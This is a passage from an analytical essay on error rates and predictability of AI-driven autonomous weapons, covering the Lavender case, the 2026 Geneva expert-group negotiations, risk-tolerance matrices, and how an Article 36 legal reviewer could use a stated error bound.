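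If the officers' account is true, the critics have the stronger case. The mistake was in how the army reportedly used the measurement, as a reason to stop checking names. An error rate of 10% is a good reason to check them, because an officer who carefully examined ten names could expect to find one man who should not be there. The law also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 100 analysts a little over five weeks of ten-hour days. An hour is long enough to notice that the target's brother is using the phone, though it may be too short to settle whether someone is a militant.

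### From a list to a weapon

The Lavender case doesn't show how accurate an autonomous weapon would be. Lavender classifies people from records of their lives, and membership of an armed group is much more a matter of definition than whether a vehicle carries a radar. No one has published how many of the people the army struck were wrongly marked, so we can't tell whether even the reported 10% error rate was accurate in practice.

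The Lavender case is better evidence of how an organisation under pressure may use a number. The officers say the army accepted an accuracy rate without a confidence level or a stable definition, kept relying on it as the threshold moved, and dropped the checks that could have exposed a change in it. An autonomous weapon would also remove the 20-second human check that remained.

Such a weapon would have a threshold, like the search munitions. If soldiers could lower it in the field, they would have the same reason to do so as B.'s unit, a shortage of targets. The maker could prevent this by locking the threshold at the setting the testers used.

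## The Geneva talks of 2026: "adequately predictable" without a number

No treaty sets an error rate for a learned weapon or stops an army from lowering the threshold at which the weapon attacks. In 2026 the GGE, the group of government experts in Geneva, came close to adopting a general requirement of predictability. Its mandate was to agree by consensus, before the end of the year, on elements of an instrument for lethal autonomous weapons. The mandate left open whether that instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

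The December 18, 2025, version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The group had accepted the text's wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole text did.

The word "limited" comes from existing law. Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. That rule does not require the attacker to anticipate the effects, so "anticipated" adds a requirement of predictability in the ICRC's broad sense, meaning knowledge of the outcome.

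How demanding the clause is depends on what a commander has to anticipate. Suppose he sends the imagined munition, with its 1% error rate per object, over an area with five civilian vehicles. He can anticipate a 5% chance of at least one wrongful engagement, but not which vehicle the munition would hit. If he must foresee each strike, the clause bans this munition and probably most other loitering weapons. If knowing the odds is enough, he could also send it over 100 vehicles, because he can anticipate the 63% chance of a wrongful engagement just as well. The word "limited" would then be almost the only restriction on him.

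### The argument over an adverb

That ban concerned the use of a weapon in particular circumstances. The chair restored a separate paragraph on the predictability and reliability of the weapon itself in the rolling text of June 5, 2026, and kept it in the draft final report of July 7. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 (Hankyoreh 21), in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), describes the paragraph as requiring states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain a weapon's operation to a sufficient degree. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) called the draft's requirements essential to meaningful human control, including the requirement that weapons be "adequately predictable and reliable".

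The group met for the last time from August 31 to September 4. Much of the public record of that week consists of speech-recognition transcripts, such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). According to the transcript, the chair told delegates on the first day that nobody in the secretariat had checked the text for accuracy. The software often writes "power" where the chair evidently said "para". The transcripts are good evidence of each delegation's position, but weaker evidence of its exact words.

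On September 2 the delegates debated the paragraph, then numbered 40(c). The chair's wording by then required predictability without a qualifier. Singapore noted that several delegations, such as the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. It therefore supported France and Australia, which wanted to put back "adequately" or "sufficiently". Japan supported the French proposal, and the United Kingdom asked for "sufficiently".

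Adding "adequately" doesn't answer the Emirati question, because one maker could call a weapon with a 1% error rate adequately predictable and another could say the same of a weapon with a 10% error rate. But the qualifier is useful because, without it, an opponent of the paragraph could read "predictable" as "perfectly predictable", which no maker of a learned recogniser can promise.

Australia came closest to saying what "adequately" means. It wanted a system predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment and to ensure that the weapon's functioning and effects comply with IHL. Under this standard, how predictable a weapon must be depends on the decision a person has to make. A commander considering an area with five civilian vehicles needs to know whether the error rate is nearer 1% or 10%, because the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is 5% in the first case and 41%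 in the second. He can't make that judgment if the maker tells him only that the weapon is highly reliable.

Ukraine, Mexico, Spain, Panama and Peru wanted to keep the criteria. Ukraine called the paragraph "ordinary common sense", since anyone responsible for such a weapon has an interest in its being reliable and predictable. Its support shows that a government at war can want such rules. Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability cornerstones of compliance with IHL.

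According to Hankyoreh 21, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. Even the United Kingdom, which was willing to keep most of the paragraph, acknowledged that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. It suggested dropping "traceable", which it understood as the ability to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output, and referring only to explainability.

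The next day a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Predictability would mean the ability to reliably anticipate the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. This is quite close to a probabilistic bound, because it refers to operating conditions and "performance" could include a named error such as a wrongful engagement. But it includes no rate or confidence level, so two governments could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a particular weapon met it.

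Türkiye argued the same day that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. Pakistan agreed that it was unattainable and said it wasn't asking for it, but said that systems still had to be predictable. Both were right. A rate would have been the natural way to express what Pakistan wanted, but the draft didn't contain one.

### Predictability by implication

Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) proposed a different solution in a joint statement. They acknowledged that no IHL treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, but called it "an implicit operational necessity" because an attacker can't take precautions or judge proportionality without some ability to foresee an attack's effects.

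They also thought the uncertainty about the four terms was a valid concern, and preferred to spread the substance across the text instead of collecting labels in one paragraph. They thought much of it was already there, since the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate covered predictability, and the clauses on testing and biased data covered reliability. For traceability, they proposed a new sentence telling states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. With that addition, they said, the text would preserve the substance of paragraph 40(c) even if delegates could not agree on the paragraph itself.

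The legal argument is strong, but it doesn't establish how much foresight is enough. An artillery officer also has to foresee the effects of an attack, and IHL sets no percentage for the spread of the shells.

The delegates also disagreed about testing, which determines whether any stated rate would be meaningful. Paragraph 40(a) called for testing and evaluation, including in simulations. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the simulations to be "realistic", and Ukraine explained that they should reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary", since other methods might be enough. Mexico accepted the ICRC's suggestion to refer to representativeness, and Utrecht and APILS proposed the wording "representative and anticipated operational environments".

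"Representative" is the most useful of these words, because a simulation can look realistic and still contain the wrong mix of vehicles. Utrecht and APILS warned of much the same problem when they objected to deleting "variable" before "environments". Without that word, they said, states could test a weapon in a narrow range of places that did not reflect its actual use.

### What the report of September 4 kept

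On September 3 the chair circulated a revised draft that kept the disputed terms. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms under IHL, but said the paragraph mattered greatly to many others. He had therefore added an explanation of what each concept required. He had also weakened a related duty so that it required only that people be able to understand a weapon, because, he explained, it is difficult to ensure that they do.

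Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium warned against diluting the text further. The United States said its main remaining concern was that the report should state legal principles correctly and make clear where a provision was not one. A free-standing requirement of predictability was vulnerable to this objection, because even its supporters could derive it only from other rules.

The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on September 4. According to Hankyoreh 21, the report does not contain the words predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also reports that these words were removed, and names Russia and the United States among the countries that weakened the text.

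Hankyoreh 21 adds that the group deleted the ban on using weapons with effects that "cannot be anticipated and limited". Israel had asked on September 2 to keep only the part about limiting effects. It argued that IHL requires an attacker to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information available, but does not require it to foresee the weapon's effects. It added that unexpected things often happen on a battlefield. The United States considered the ban redundant because another provision already required states to use these weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria said it could not understand the objections, because the clause had long been in the text, no delegation had challenged it, and it fully reflected existing obligations.

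The paragraph numbers fit this account, though they don't prove it. On September 3, the chair deleted a paragraph above the provision on legal reviews, which moved the provision from paragraph 39 to 38. By the next day it was paragraph 37, so the group had removed at least one more paragraph above it.

Utrecht and APILS had expected the ban to preserve the idea of predictability if paragraph 40(c) failed, but they lost that fallback if both provisions were dropped. The closest surviving requirement is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the chair's summary a week later in the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report also requires control and human judgment, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that nobody can exercise judgment over a weapon without some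 idea of what it will do.

The surviving requirement is a much weaker basis for demanding a number. A commander can understand a weapon with a 10% error rate as well as one with a 0.1% error rate, if someone has measured both. The requirement would count against a weapon whose error rate nobody knew, but it gives no guidance on how high a known rate may be.

Two of the other deletions that Hankyoreh 21 lists may matter more for learned weapons than the adjectives do. The June draft included a limit on the number of engagements a weapon could carry out autonomously. Such a limit holds even if the recogniser performs badly or an enemy uses decoys. The draft also called for a new review when a state modified a weapon in a way that affected how it identified or attacked targets. That clause could have covered a retrained network, whose old test record may no longer apply.

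The list also includes a rule against changing a weapon's targets or mission parameters without human approval, though some version of it may have survived. In the United Nations transcript from the last day, Türkiye stated its understanding that paragraph 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised.

### An instrument by 2028

In its report, the GGE recommended that the Convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations and blamed a few delegations for proposing fundamental changes at the last minute. It wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that more discussion would not resolve what the group had failed to settle. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted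 the group to remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye had already said that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

The conference, scheduled for November 16 to 20, produced a compromise. Governments will work on an instrument until 2028, and its legal status remains open, according to Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st*. The instrument could become a binding protocol, like the 1996 protocol that set percentages for mines, or a political declaration. The choice may affect the wording, since a government that would refuse a binding error rate might accept one as a goal.

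### Thresholds for tolerable risk

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard, Novelli, Floridi and Taddeo, 2025) proposes a way to decide how much risk is acceptable. It adapts a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC analyses a risk through the hazard, people's exposure and vulnerability to it, and their response. For the crane lorries at the container port, the hazard is the network's mistake, and exposure depends on how many lorries are there. Vulnerability depends on whether people are inside them, and the response could include recalling the munition.

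Blanchard and colleagues then use a matrix that combines the likelihood of an event with its severity. Tolerance thresholds in the matrix separate the risks a community will accept from those it won't. An invented version for the munition might look like this.

| Chance per mission | Death of one driver | Loss of a full bus | Loss of a whole convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Tolerable | Tolerable with restrictions | Intolerable |
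| 1% to 10% | Tolerable with restrictions | Intolerable | Intolerable |
| Above 10% | Intolerable | Intolerable | Intolerable |

If the five civilian vehicles in an area are all lorries with only a driver, the munition has a 5% chance of a wrongful engagement, which puts it in the middle row of the matrix's first column. With 100 such lorries, the chance rises to 63% and the risk becomes intolerable. The rating therefore applies to a use of the weapon in a particular place, which makes it harder for a seller to rely on a single favourable percentage.

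The matrix can also penalise weapons that all fail together, because the loss of ten lorries at once belongs in a more severe column than the loss of one. A limit on the chance of any wrongful engagement would favour such weapons.

The matrix is qualitative, and experts would place events in it using their background knowledge. This helps where test data are scarce, but it has the same problem as "adequately", since one expert may call an event "unlikely" that another would call "likely". The IPCC addresses this by assigning probabilities to its terms. "Very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10%, "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Diplomats could do the same for a weapon without adopting one percentage for every use.

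They would also have to choose whether to state the probability per mission or per campaign. A single mission over five civilian vehicles has a 5% chance of a wrongful engagement, which is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. The chance of at least one is about 40% over ten such missions, or "about as likely as not", and 92% over 50 missions, or "very likely". An army could get a more favourable rating for its weapon by reporting the risk of a single mission, although the people under the flight path face the risk of the whole campaign.

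### Whose tolerance counts

Blanchard and colleagues want many kinds of stakeholders to set the thresholds through deliberation, based on how much risk the community is willing to accept. They recognise that the relevant community is hard to define when the regulation is international.

The difficulty is worse for weapons than for most dangerous technologies. People who live near a chemical plant bear much of its risk, but some of them work there, and they may be able to vote for the government that regulates it. A munition protects one country's soldiers and endangers civilians who often live in another. Those civilians cannot vote in the country that launches it, and their own government may be a party to the war.

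The choice of community could change the required error rate a hundredfold. Suppose the attacking country's public would tolerate a 10% chance of a wrongful engagement on each mission, while the residents of the port would tolerate 0.1%. With five civilian vehicles in the search area, the public's threshold allows an error rate of about 2% per vehicle, which testers could support with about 150 independent encounters without an error. The residents' threshold allows about 0.02%, which would take about 15,000 such encounters.

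Averaging the two answers would let people who face no danger outvote those who do. Giving the residents a veto would respect the people at risk, but they might reasonably refuse every attack on their city, including lawful ones. IHL prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. It doesn't require the residents' consent or set a numerical ratio between harm and advantage.

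The CCW is an obvious forum for setting a threshold, but its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block it. In September they could not agree to keep the word "predictable", so a matrix with agreed probabilities seems unlikely soon. A group of willing governments could adopt one sooner, but their agreement would lack the authority of a global one and would probably exclude some of the largest makers of these weapons.

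### A numerical limit or a qualitative standard

The best argument for a number is that people can check compliance against it. If an instrument required only that weapons be "adequately predictable", a government could approve almost anything without clearly breaching it. The American bills that demand "sufficient confidence" have the same weakness. A numerical limit would also force makers to test for wrongful engagements. Governments in this forum have adopted percentages before, in the 1996 mines protocol.

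A single percentage for all autonomous weapons would be a mistake, because the same error rate per object could be acceptable over an empty sea and disastrous over a city. A limit per mission would account for the number of objects a weapon encounters, but as with the M85 bomblet, a weapon could meet the limit in tests and exceed it several times over in war.

Other governments would also struggle to verify the figure. On the last day of the talks, Türkiye recorded its view that nothing in the report required states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Armies have another reason for secrecy, because publishing error rates by terrain would show an enemy where the weapon is weakest.

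The GGE's definition adds a more technical problem. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that paragraph 25 covers weapons and other components "operating together", and that in a network the combination may change with circumstances. One drone may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire. An error rate measured with one camera doesn't necessarily apply with another, so a network could need a separate bound for every combination it might form.

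A qualitative standard suits such variety better. Under Australia's version, the question is whether people know enough about a particular weapon in a particular place to make the judgment the law requires. That is the right question, and it could not be settled by a universal percentage. The drawback is that the army using the weapon will normally answer it, often under pressure to attack.

It can also be argued that predictability is the wrong standard, because a munition that attacks every crane lorry is predictable but still a terrible weapon. Israel makes a similar argument, that an attacker should be judged by whether he reasonably assessed the expected harm, not by whether he could foresee what the weapon would do. On this view, regulators should focus on civilian harm and the attacker's care, and leave predictability to engineers.

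This works well against a demand for absolute predictability, but not against a demand for a stated error rate, because expected harm is a prediction. A commander who sends a learned munition over five lorries can't reasonably estimate the harm without some idea of how often it mistakes lorries for targets. Israel's test therefore seems to require the kind of predictability that a bound on the error rate provides, though it doesn't require anyone to foresee each strike.

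The 2022 report *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, which Taddeo and other colleagues wrote for CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, gives a reason not to reduce predictability to harm. It defines the "predictability problem" as the difficulty of foreseeing an AI system's behaviour, whether the outcome is correct or an error. A munition might almost never attack a civilian vehicle but miss radars on days that nobody could forecast. It would do well in a matrix of civilian risk, but a pilot who relied on it to clear a route through enemy air defences could reasonably call it unpredictable.

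The most promising approach is probably to require numerical limits but let each government set its own. An instrument could require governments to specify a maximum rate of wrongful engagements, a confidence level and the operating conditions for each learned weapon before fielding it. It could also forbid use outside those conditions. "Adequately predictable" would then mean that the weapon had met a limit set in advance.

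A government could still choose a lax limit or keep it secret. But its officials would have to sign off on a figure such as 10%, and a later inquiry could compare that figure with what happened. The sentence Utrecht and APILS proposed on operational logs would help with this comparison if the logs also recorded the harmless objects a weapon passed without attacking.

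## Article 36 legal review: what a reviewer can do with an error bound

If governments had to state a maximum error rate for each learned weapon, the lawyer who conducts the Article 36 review would be one of the first people to rely on it. She has to determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the weapon must not enter service if every use would be unlawful, but she can approve it with restrictions if only some uses would be. She judges the weapon's normal or expected use, not every way a soldier could misuse it, and she doesn't have to decide whether it is efficient, affordable or ethical.

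Suppose the army gives the reviewer a file on a loitering munition with a single test result: "at most 2% wrongful engagements per encounter, 95% confidence, against armoured vehicles in open terrain". The result has all five parts of a probabilistic bound, which is more than governments provided when they quoted dud rates for cluster munitions.

### Reading the file

The reviewer should start by finding out what "encounter" means. If the testers counted every object the munition flew past, and nine out of ten were real enemy vehicles, the munition could attack 20% of the harmless objects and still meet a 2% bound on mistaken attacks over all encounters. The figure is far more useful as a share of harmless objects, so we assume from here on that the testers calculated it that way.

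The error bound still applies to an average over different kinds of object. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical drone that identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If one harmless object in five on the test range was a bus, and the drone made no other mistakes, it would misidentify 2% of harmless objects overall, which is consistent with the file. The reviewer therefore needs the error rate for each type of object.

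"Armoured vehicles" is not a legal category either. It includes armoured ambulances, which the law specially protects, and vehicles driven by United Nations peacekeepers. A lawyer is more likely than an engineer to notice that the 2% leaves out attacks on these vehicles if the testers counted every armoured vehicle as a correct target.

The "open terrain" in the tests has to match the terrain where the army expects to use the munition. If the army plans to send it over farming villages, the testers have measured the wrong thing. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist for using the vehicle only in the conditions where it works. She can do the same for the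 munition if "open terrain" is defined so that an officer can identify it on a map.

### Indiscriminate by nature

Buchan next checks whether a treaty specifically bans or restricts the weapon. The error bound is irrelevant to this check. If the munition had an incendiary warhead, for example, the restrictions on incendiary weapons would apply however accurate its recogniser was.

She then turns to the general rules, including the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and van Engers give the example of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket used in the Yugoslav wars. In 2007 the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal regarded it as an indiscriminate weapon because its characteristics made it impossible to direct at specific targets in Zagreb. Lawyers have long judged artillery, bombs and missiles partly by how often and how far they miss. They have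 never required perfect accuracy, and an isolated malfunction doesn't make a weapon unlawful.

By this standard the file is fairly good evidence for the munition, which does not engage at least 98% of harmless objects in open terrain. But Kwik and van Engers also write that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will perform unforeseeably. A 2% chance may be remote for one encounter, but over 35 independent encounters it becomes a 51% chance of at least one wrongful engagement. Kwik and van Engers urge governments to consider what quantitative standard of reliability would be acceptable for opaque AI. Without such a standard, the reviewer can reasonably find that the munition is not indiscriminate by nature in open terrain, and require as a condition that its software keep it within a mapped area of such terrain.

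### Effects that an attacker can limit

A weapon is also unlawful if its user cannot limit its effects as IHL requires. The bound applies to how often the munition picks a wrong target, but not to how many people an explosion kills or what happens to a munition that comes down without finding a target.

The error bound does not limit the total number of wrongful engagements either. If the army releases 50 munitions and each passes 20 harmless objects before it finds a real target, about 17 could attack something harmless at the 2% ceiling. All 50 could do so if they share a fault that the day's weather triggers. The reviewer can cap the number in the air at once, set a maximum flight time, and require each munition to disarm itself when that time runs out. The ICRC wants similar limits, including self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary.

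### Distinction and the rule on doubt

Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must take every feasible step to check that a target is a military objective. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the object is in law, and confirming that it is the object about to be hit. When a weapon selects its own targets, people can do the legal classification in advance, for example by deciding that enemy armoured vehicles are lawful targets. But nobody can confirm a particular vehicle's identity before launch, because the weapon has not yet found one.

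How much this matters depends on what the weapon recognises. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy looks for the emissions of hostile radars, and those emissions make a radar a target. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb with automatic target recognition, matches camera images to learned features that only stand in for the legally relevant ones. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina 2024), a doctoral thesis on IHL and the development of AI for targeting, also examines the legal implications of such "proxy data". The munition in the file is like the SPICE-250. The reliability of its match depends on how often something that looks like an enemy armoured vehicle is one, and the error rate is the reviewer's main evidence of this.

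The law also presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and has a similar rule for objects normally used for civilian purposes. The reviewer therefore wants to know how likely an object is to be a lawful target, given that the munition is about to attack it. The file contains the reverse, which is how likely the munition is to attack an object, given that it is harmless. To convert one into the other, she needs the share of real targets that the munition recognises and attacks, s, and the number of harmless objects for each real target in the area, r. At the 2% ceiling,

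chance that an attacked object is a lawful target = s / (s + 0.02r)

If the munition recognises 80% of real targets, the results are as follows.

| Harmless objects per real target | Chance that an attacked object is a lawful target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 29% |

The error rate is 2% in every row. Neither s nor r is in the file. The testers can supply s, but r depends on where the army is fighting and will change during a war. The reviewer can set a maximum for r, such as ten harmless vehicles per enemy armoured vehicle, and require a reconnaissance flight before each launch to check that r is within it.

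### How certain an attacker has to be

The reviewer now has a percentage to compare with the legal standard, but governments disagree about what that standard is. Sari collects several versions.

| Source | Required certainty |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary, 1987 | Even slight doubt requires more information |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit only of "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | A lawful target must be more likely than not |
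| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" |

Many lawyers reject the ICRC commentary's version as unrealistic, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Only Norway's version converts directly into a number, a probability above 50%. With just under 40 harmless objects per real target, the munition would meet it on average, but almost half of its attacks would be wrongful. Many individual attacks would also fall below 50%, whereas a soldier who applies Norway's standard has to meet it every time he fires.

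Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, think it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold of certainty. They present the factors in a targeting decision as formulas to show how each depends on the others, but warn against using the formulas for mechanical calculation. They leave it to the "reasonable" commander to judge when an attacker is certain enough. Sari agrees that the required certainty varies with the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistake, and cites the legal scholar Adil Haque's *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) as an earlier version of the idea.

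Under a basic rule from decision theory, such a threshold depends on how the harm of hitting a harmless object compares with the good of hitting a real target. If the harm is H and the good is B, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance that the target is real exceeds H / (H + B). If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 90%, and the munition could meet it with up to about four harmless objects per real target. If the harm is 99 times the good, the threshold is 99%, and there could be at most two harmless objects for every five real targets. The law does not set values for H and B, and governments are unlikely to publish the values they use.

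Another objection in principle is that a sliding threshold would give a family in a car less protection on a day when the enemy's tanks mattered more. Proportionality already weighs military advantage against civilian harm, whereas distinction is supposed to protect civilians from deliberate attack however much an attacker would gain. A fixed minimum such as Norway's, with the threshold rising above it when a mistake would be worse, would answer at least part of this objection.

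Sari thinks a machine can follow the legal rule that doubtful objects be treated as civilian if it holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set threshold. The remaining question is whether a reasonable commander would accept that threshold. This argument is persuasive only if the confidence scores reflect how often the machine is right. The US Air Force's experimental missile-finding program was 90% confident when it was right about 25% of the time. The reviewer should therefore ask how often objects that scored just above the threshold turned out to be real targets, in a mix of traffic like the one the army expects.

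### Proportionality

Trumbull describes a weapon that circles over 100 square miles for 24 hours, looking for tanks. It might find one in an open field where fighting is under way, or one driving through a town. Attacking either tank would be a correct engagement, so the reviewer would learn nothing about the civilians in the town even from an error rate of zero.

Sari argues that nobody can assess proportionality until the weapon has chosen a target, which happens after launch. He sees three ways to handle this. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, but this is slow. It could make the assessment itself, but current systems are widely thought to be incapable of this. Or it could break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects, which would make it less useful.

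A reviewer can write the last of these down as a condition, but it requires a second error rate, for how often the munition fails to detect people who are there. If one real target in 20 has civilians nearby and the munition misses them one time in ten, about one in 200 of its attacks on real targets will endanger civilians it should have detected. She cannot estimate this from a file that contains only the 2% figure.

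The ICRC would go further and allow these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. As long as the area is in fact free of them, this condition would protect civilians better than any plausible error rate. It would also rule out many of the uses armies want these weapons for.

### Precautions

The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so the reviewer has to ask what would reduce the risk further. Trumbull suggests flying his drone at night, when school buses are unlikely to be carrying children, and programming it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are usually parked. Operators could also use a smaller warhead in towns.

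Limits on when and where his drone flies can greatly reduce its error rate. In the mix of traffic for which the drone fits the file, 20 of every 100 harmless objects are buses, and it attacks two of them, an error rate of 2%. If the night flights and exclusion zones remove nine-tenths of the buses, it encounters two buses among 82 harmless objects, and its error rate falls to about 0.24% without any change to the software.

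But if the testers flew only by day, the 2% doesn't apply at night. The drone might make new mistakes in the dark, such as confusing a tractor's warm engine with a tank's. A restriction the lawyer adds to protect civilians can therefore take the weapon outside the conditions of its test. She should send her proposed restrictions to the testers before approving the weapon.

### An average and a particular target

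Some lawyers see little new in this. Kwik and van Engers treat a weapon's reliability as the probability that it performs satisfactorily under specified operating conditions, which is close to the definition of a bound. Trumbull points out that long-range weapons also involve uncertainty, because the situation can change between launch and impact, and that the law requires reasonable, good-faith judgments, not certainty.

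Others hold that IHL requires a judgment about each specific target, and that an average cannot provide one. The cases Sari collects support this view. In the trial of a commander named Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the Yugoslav tribunal looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the tribunal's appeals chamber insisted on assessing attacks case by case, not by the character of the zones where they took place. In *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), which Sari discusses, Damian Copeland makes a related argument from the wording of the rules. Words such as "recognise" and "doubt" describe human thinking, so a state could conclude that the law requires people to perform or directly control the functions those rules govern.

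Bomb accuracy is an imperfect precedent for a recogniser's error rate. It describes where a bomb lands after a person has chosen the target, so a perfectly accurate bomb can still hit a bus chosen by mistake. A recogniser's error rate describes how often the weapon itself chooses the wrong target. A better precedent is the evidence attackers already use to identify targets. Schmitt and Schauss ask how sure an attacker can be that an infrared image shows a military vehicle and not a civilian one. A soldier making that judgement also relies on a method that is sometimes wrong, usually without knowing how often.

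The objection to averages also goes too far. In the Milošević case the defence relied on the character of whole zones, but the munition examines each vehicle before it attacks. Its picture is evidence about that particular vehicle, and the error rate indicates how far to trust such pictures. A narrower objection is sound. The 2% error rate is an average over clear and doubtful pictures, so it can't justify an attack based on a doubtful one. The reviewer can partly address this by requiring that the munition not attack when smoke or distance makes the picture poor.

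Sari rejects the ICRC's position that legal determinations can never be delegated to a machine. If people had to make every one of them before launch, he argues, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't accept. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the shorter version of his argument, allows a verification task to be delegated only if the operator can anticipate how the system will perform it and account afterwards for how it did. An error bound helps the operator anticipate the system's performance but does little to explain why a munition hit a particular bus.

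### Performance and explanation

Buchan worries that a weapon's excellent test record in telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement" if there is no sound technical explanation for it. "Luck" is not quite the right word, because the confidence level already allows for a lucky run of trials, but an unexplained record gives no reason to expect the same results somewhere else.

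Kwik and van Engers conclude that using a fully opaque system could violate IHL. They accept that a system that is easier to interpret may perform worse, and that a better-performing weapon might save more lives, but they don't settle how to balance the two. Suppose the army can choose between two recognisers. One has an error rate of 1%, and nobody knows what it responds to. The other has an error rate of 3%, but engineers know it responds to tracks and a turret. The first would be safer over the desert where the testers flew. But if the army moves to a region full of tracked excavators, a lawyer can work out in advance that the second might attack them, whereas she would have to wait for new tests of the first. An explanation is therefore more useful the more the expected conditions of use differ from those in the trials.

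They recommend finding a system's weaknesses during development and passing them on as simple rules about when not to use it. They do not expect commanders to study the algorithm during a battle. They cite Patriot in Iraq as a case where operators did not know about the system's weaknesses because developers had paid too little attention to finding them.

### Fewer mistakes than a soldier

A common argument for autonomous weapons is that they only have to do better than people. As Kwik and van Engers describe it, lower error rates would mean less unintended harm to civilians, and many human violations come from emotion, irrationality and bias. Heller (2023) also counts cognitive biases among the limits of human decision-makers. If soldiers would attack 5% of the harmless vehicles they encountered and the munition attacks at most 2%, insisting on soldiers seems perverse.

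The argument is serious, but a reviewer usually has no figure like the 5%, because armies rarely measure how often their soldiers misidentify targets. A fair comparison would also need soldiers and munition to judge the same vehicles in the same conditions. The number of encounters matters too. If munitions that encounter 1,000 harmless vehicles replace patrols that encountered 100, wrongful engagements could rise from five to 20 even though the error rate fell from 5% to 2%.

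Critics usually reply that a machine's errors differ in kind from a soldier's. A network may attack a school bus that any soldier would recognise. Every copy of the network may make the same mistake, and an enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. A death on the bus is no worse than one caused by a frightened soldier, but a machine and a soldier with the same error rate can still pose different risks.

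This difference in kind is also a good reason to use both the analyst and the munition. If an analyst with a 5% error rate has to confirm each attack over a video link, and the munition has a 2% error rate, they will agree on a wrong target in about 0.1% of encounters, provided their mistakes are independent. If half of the munition's mistakes would also fool the analyst, the rate is 1%. Sari reads the duty to do everything feasible as requiring human involvement, other things being equal, where people can feasibly verify targets with greater confidence than a machine. Human involvement may not be feasible when jamming cuts the video link or there is no time for confirmation, and the case for relying on the munition alone is then stronger.

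Under Article 36, the reviewer has to decide whether the munition's use would be unlawful, not whether it performs better than a soldier. Using it over a city could be unlawful even if it made fewer mistakes than a tired conscript.

A stated error rate may also affect who answers for a mistake. Kwik and van Engers warn that users of an opaque system can claim they could not have foreseen an unlawful result. That claim is weaker for a commander who has read the file. If a drone with several missiles passes 500 harmless vehicles and its true error rate is close to the 2% ceiling, at least one wrongful engagement is practically certain. The International Criminal Court generally requires a defendant to have known that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". It is unclear whether a court would accept as such knowledge a near-certainty that the drone would wrongly engage some vehicle,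 when nobody could say which one.

### What reviewers have to work with

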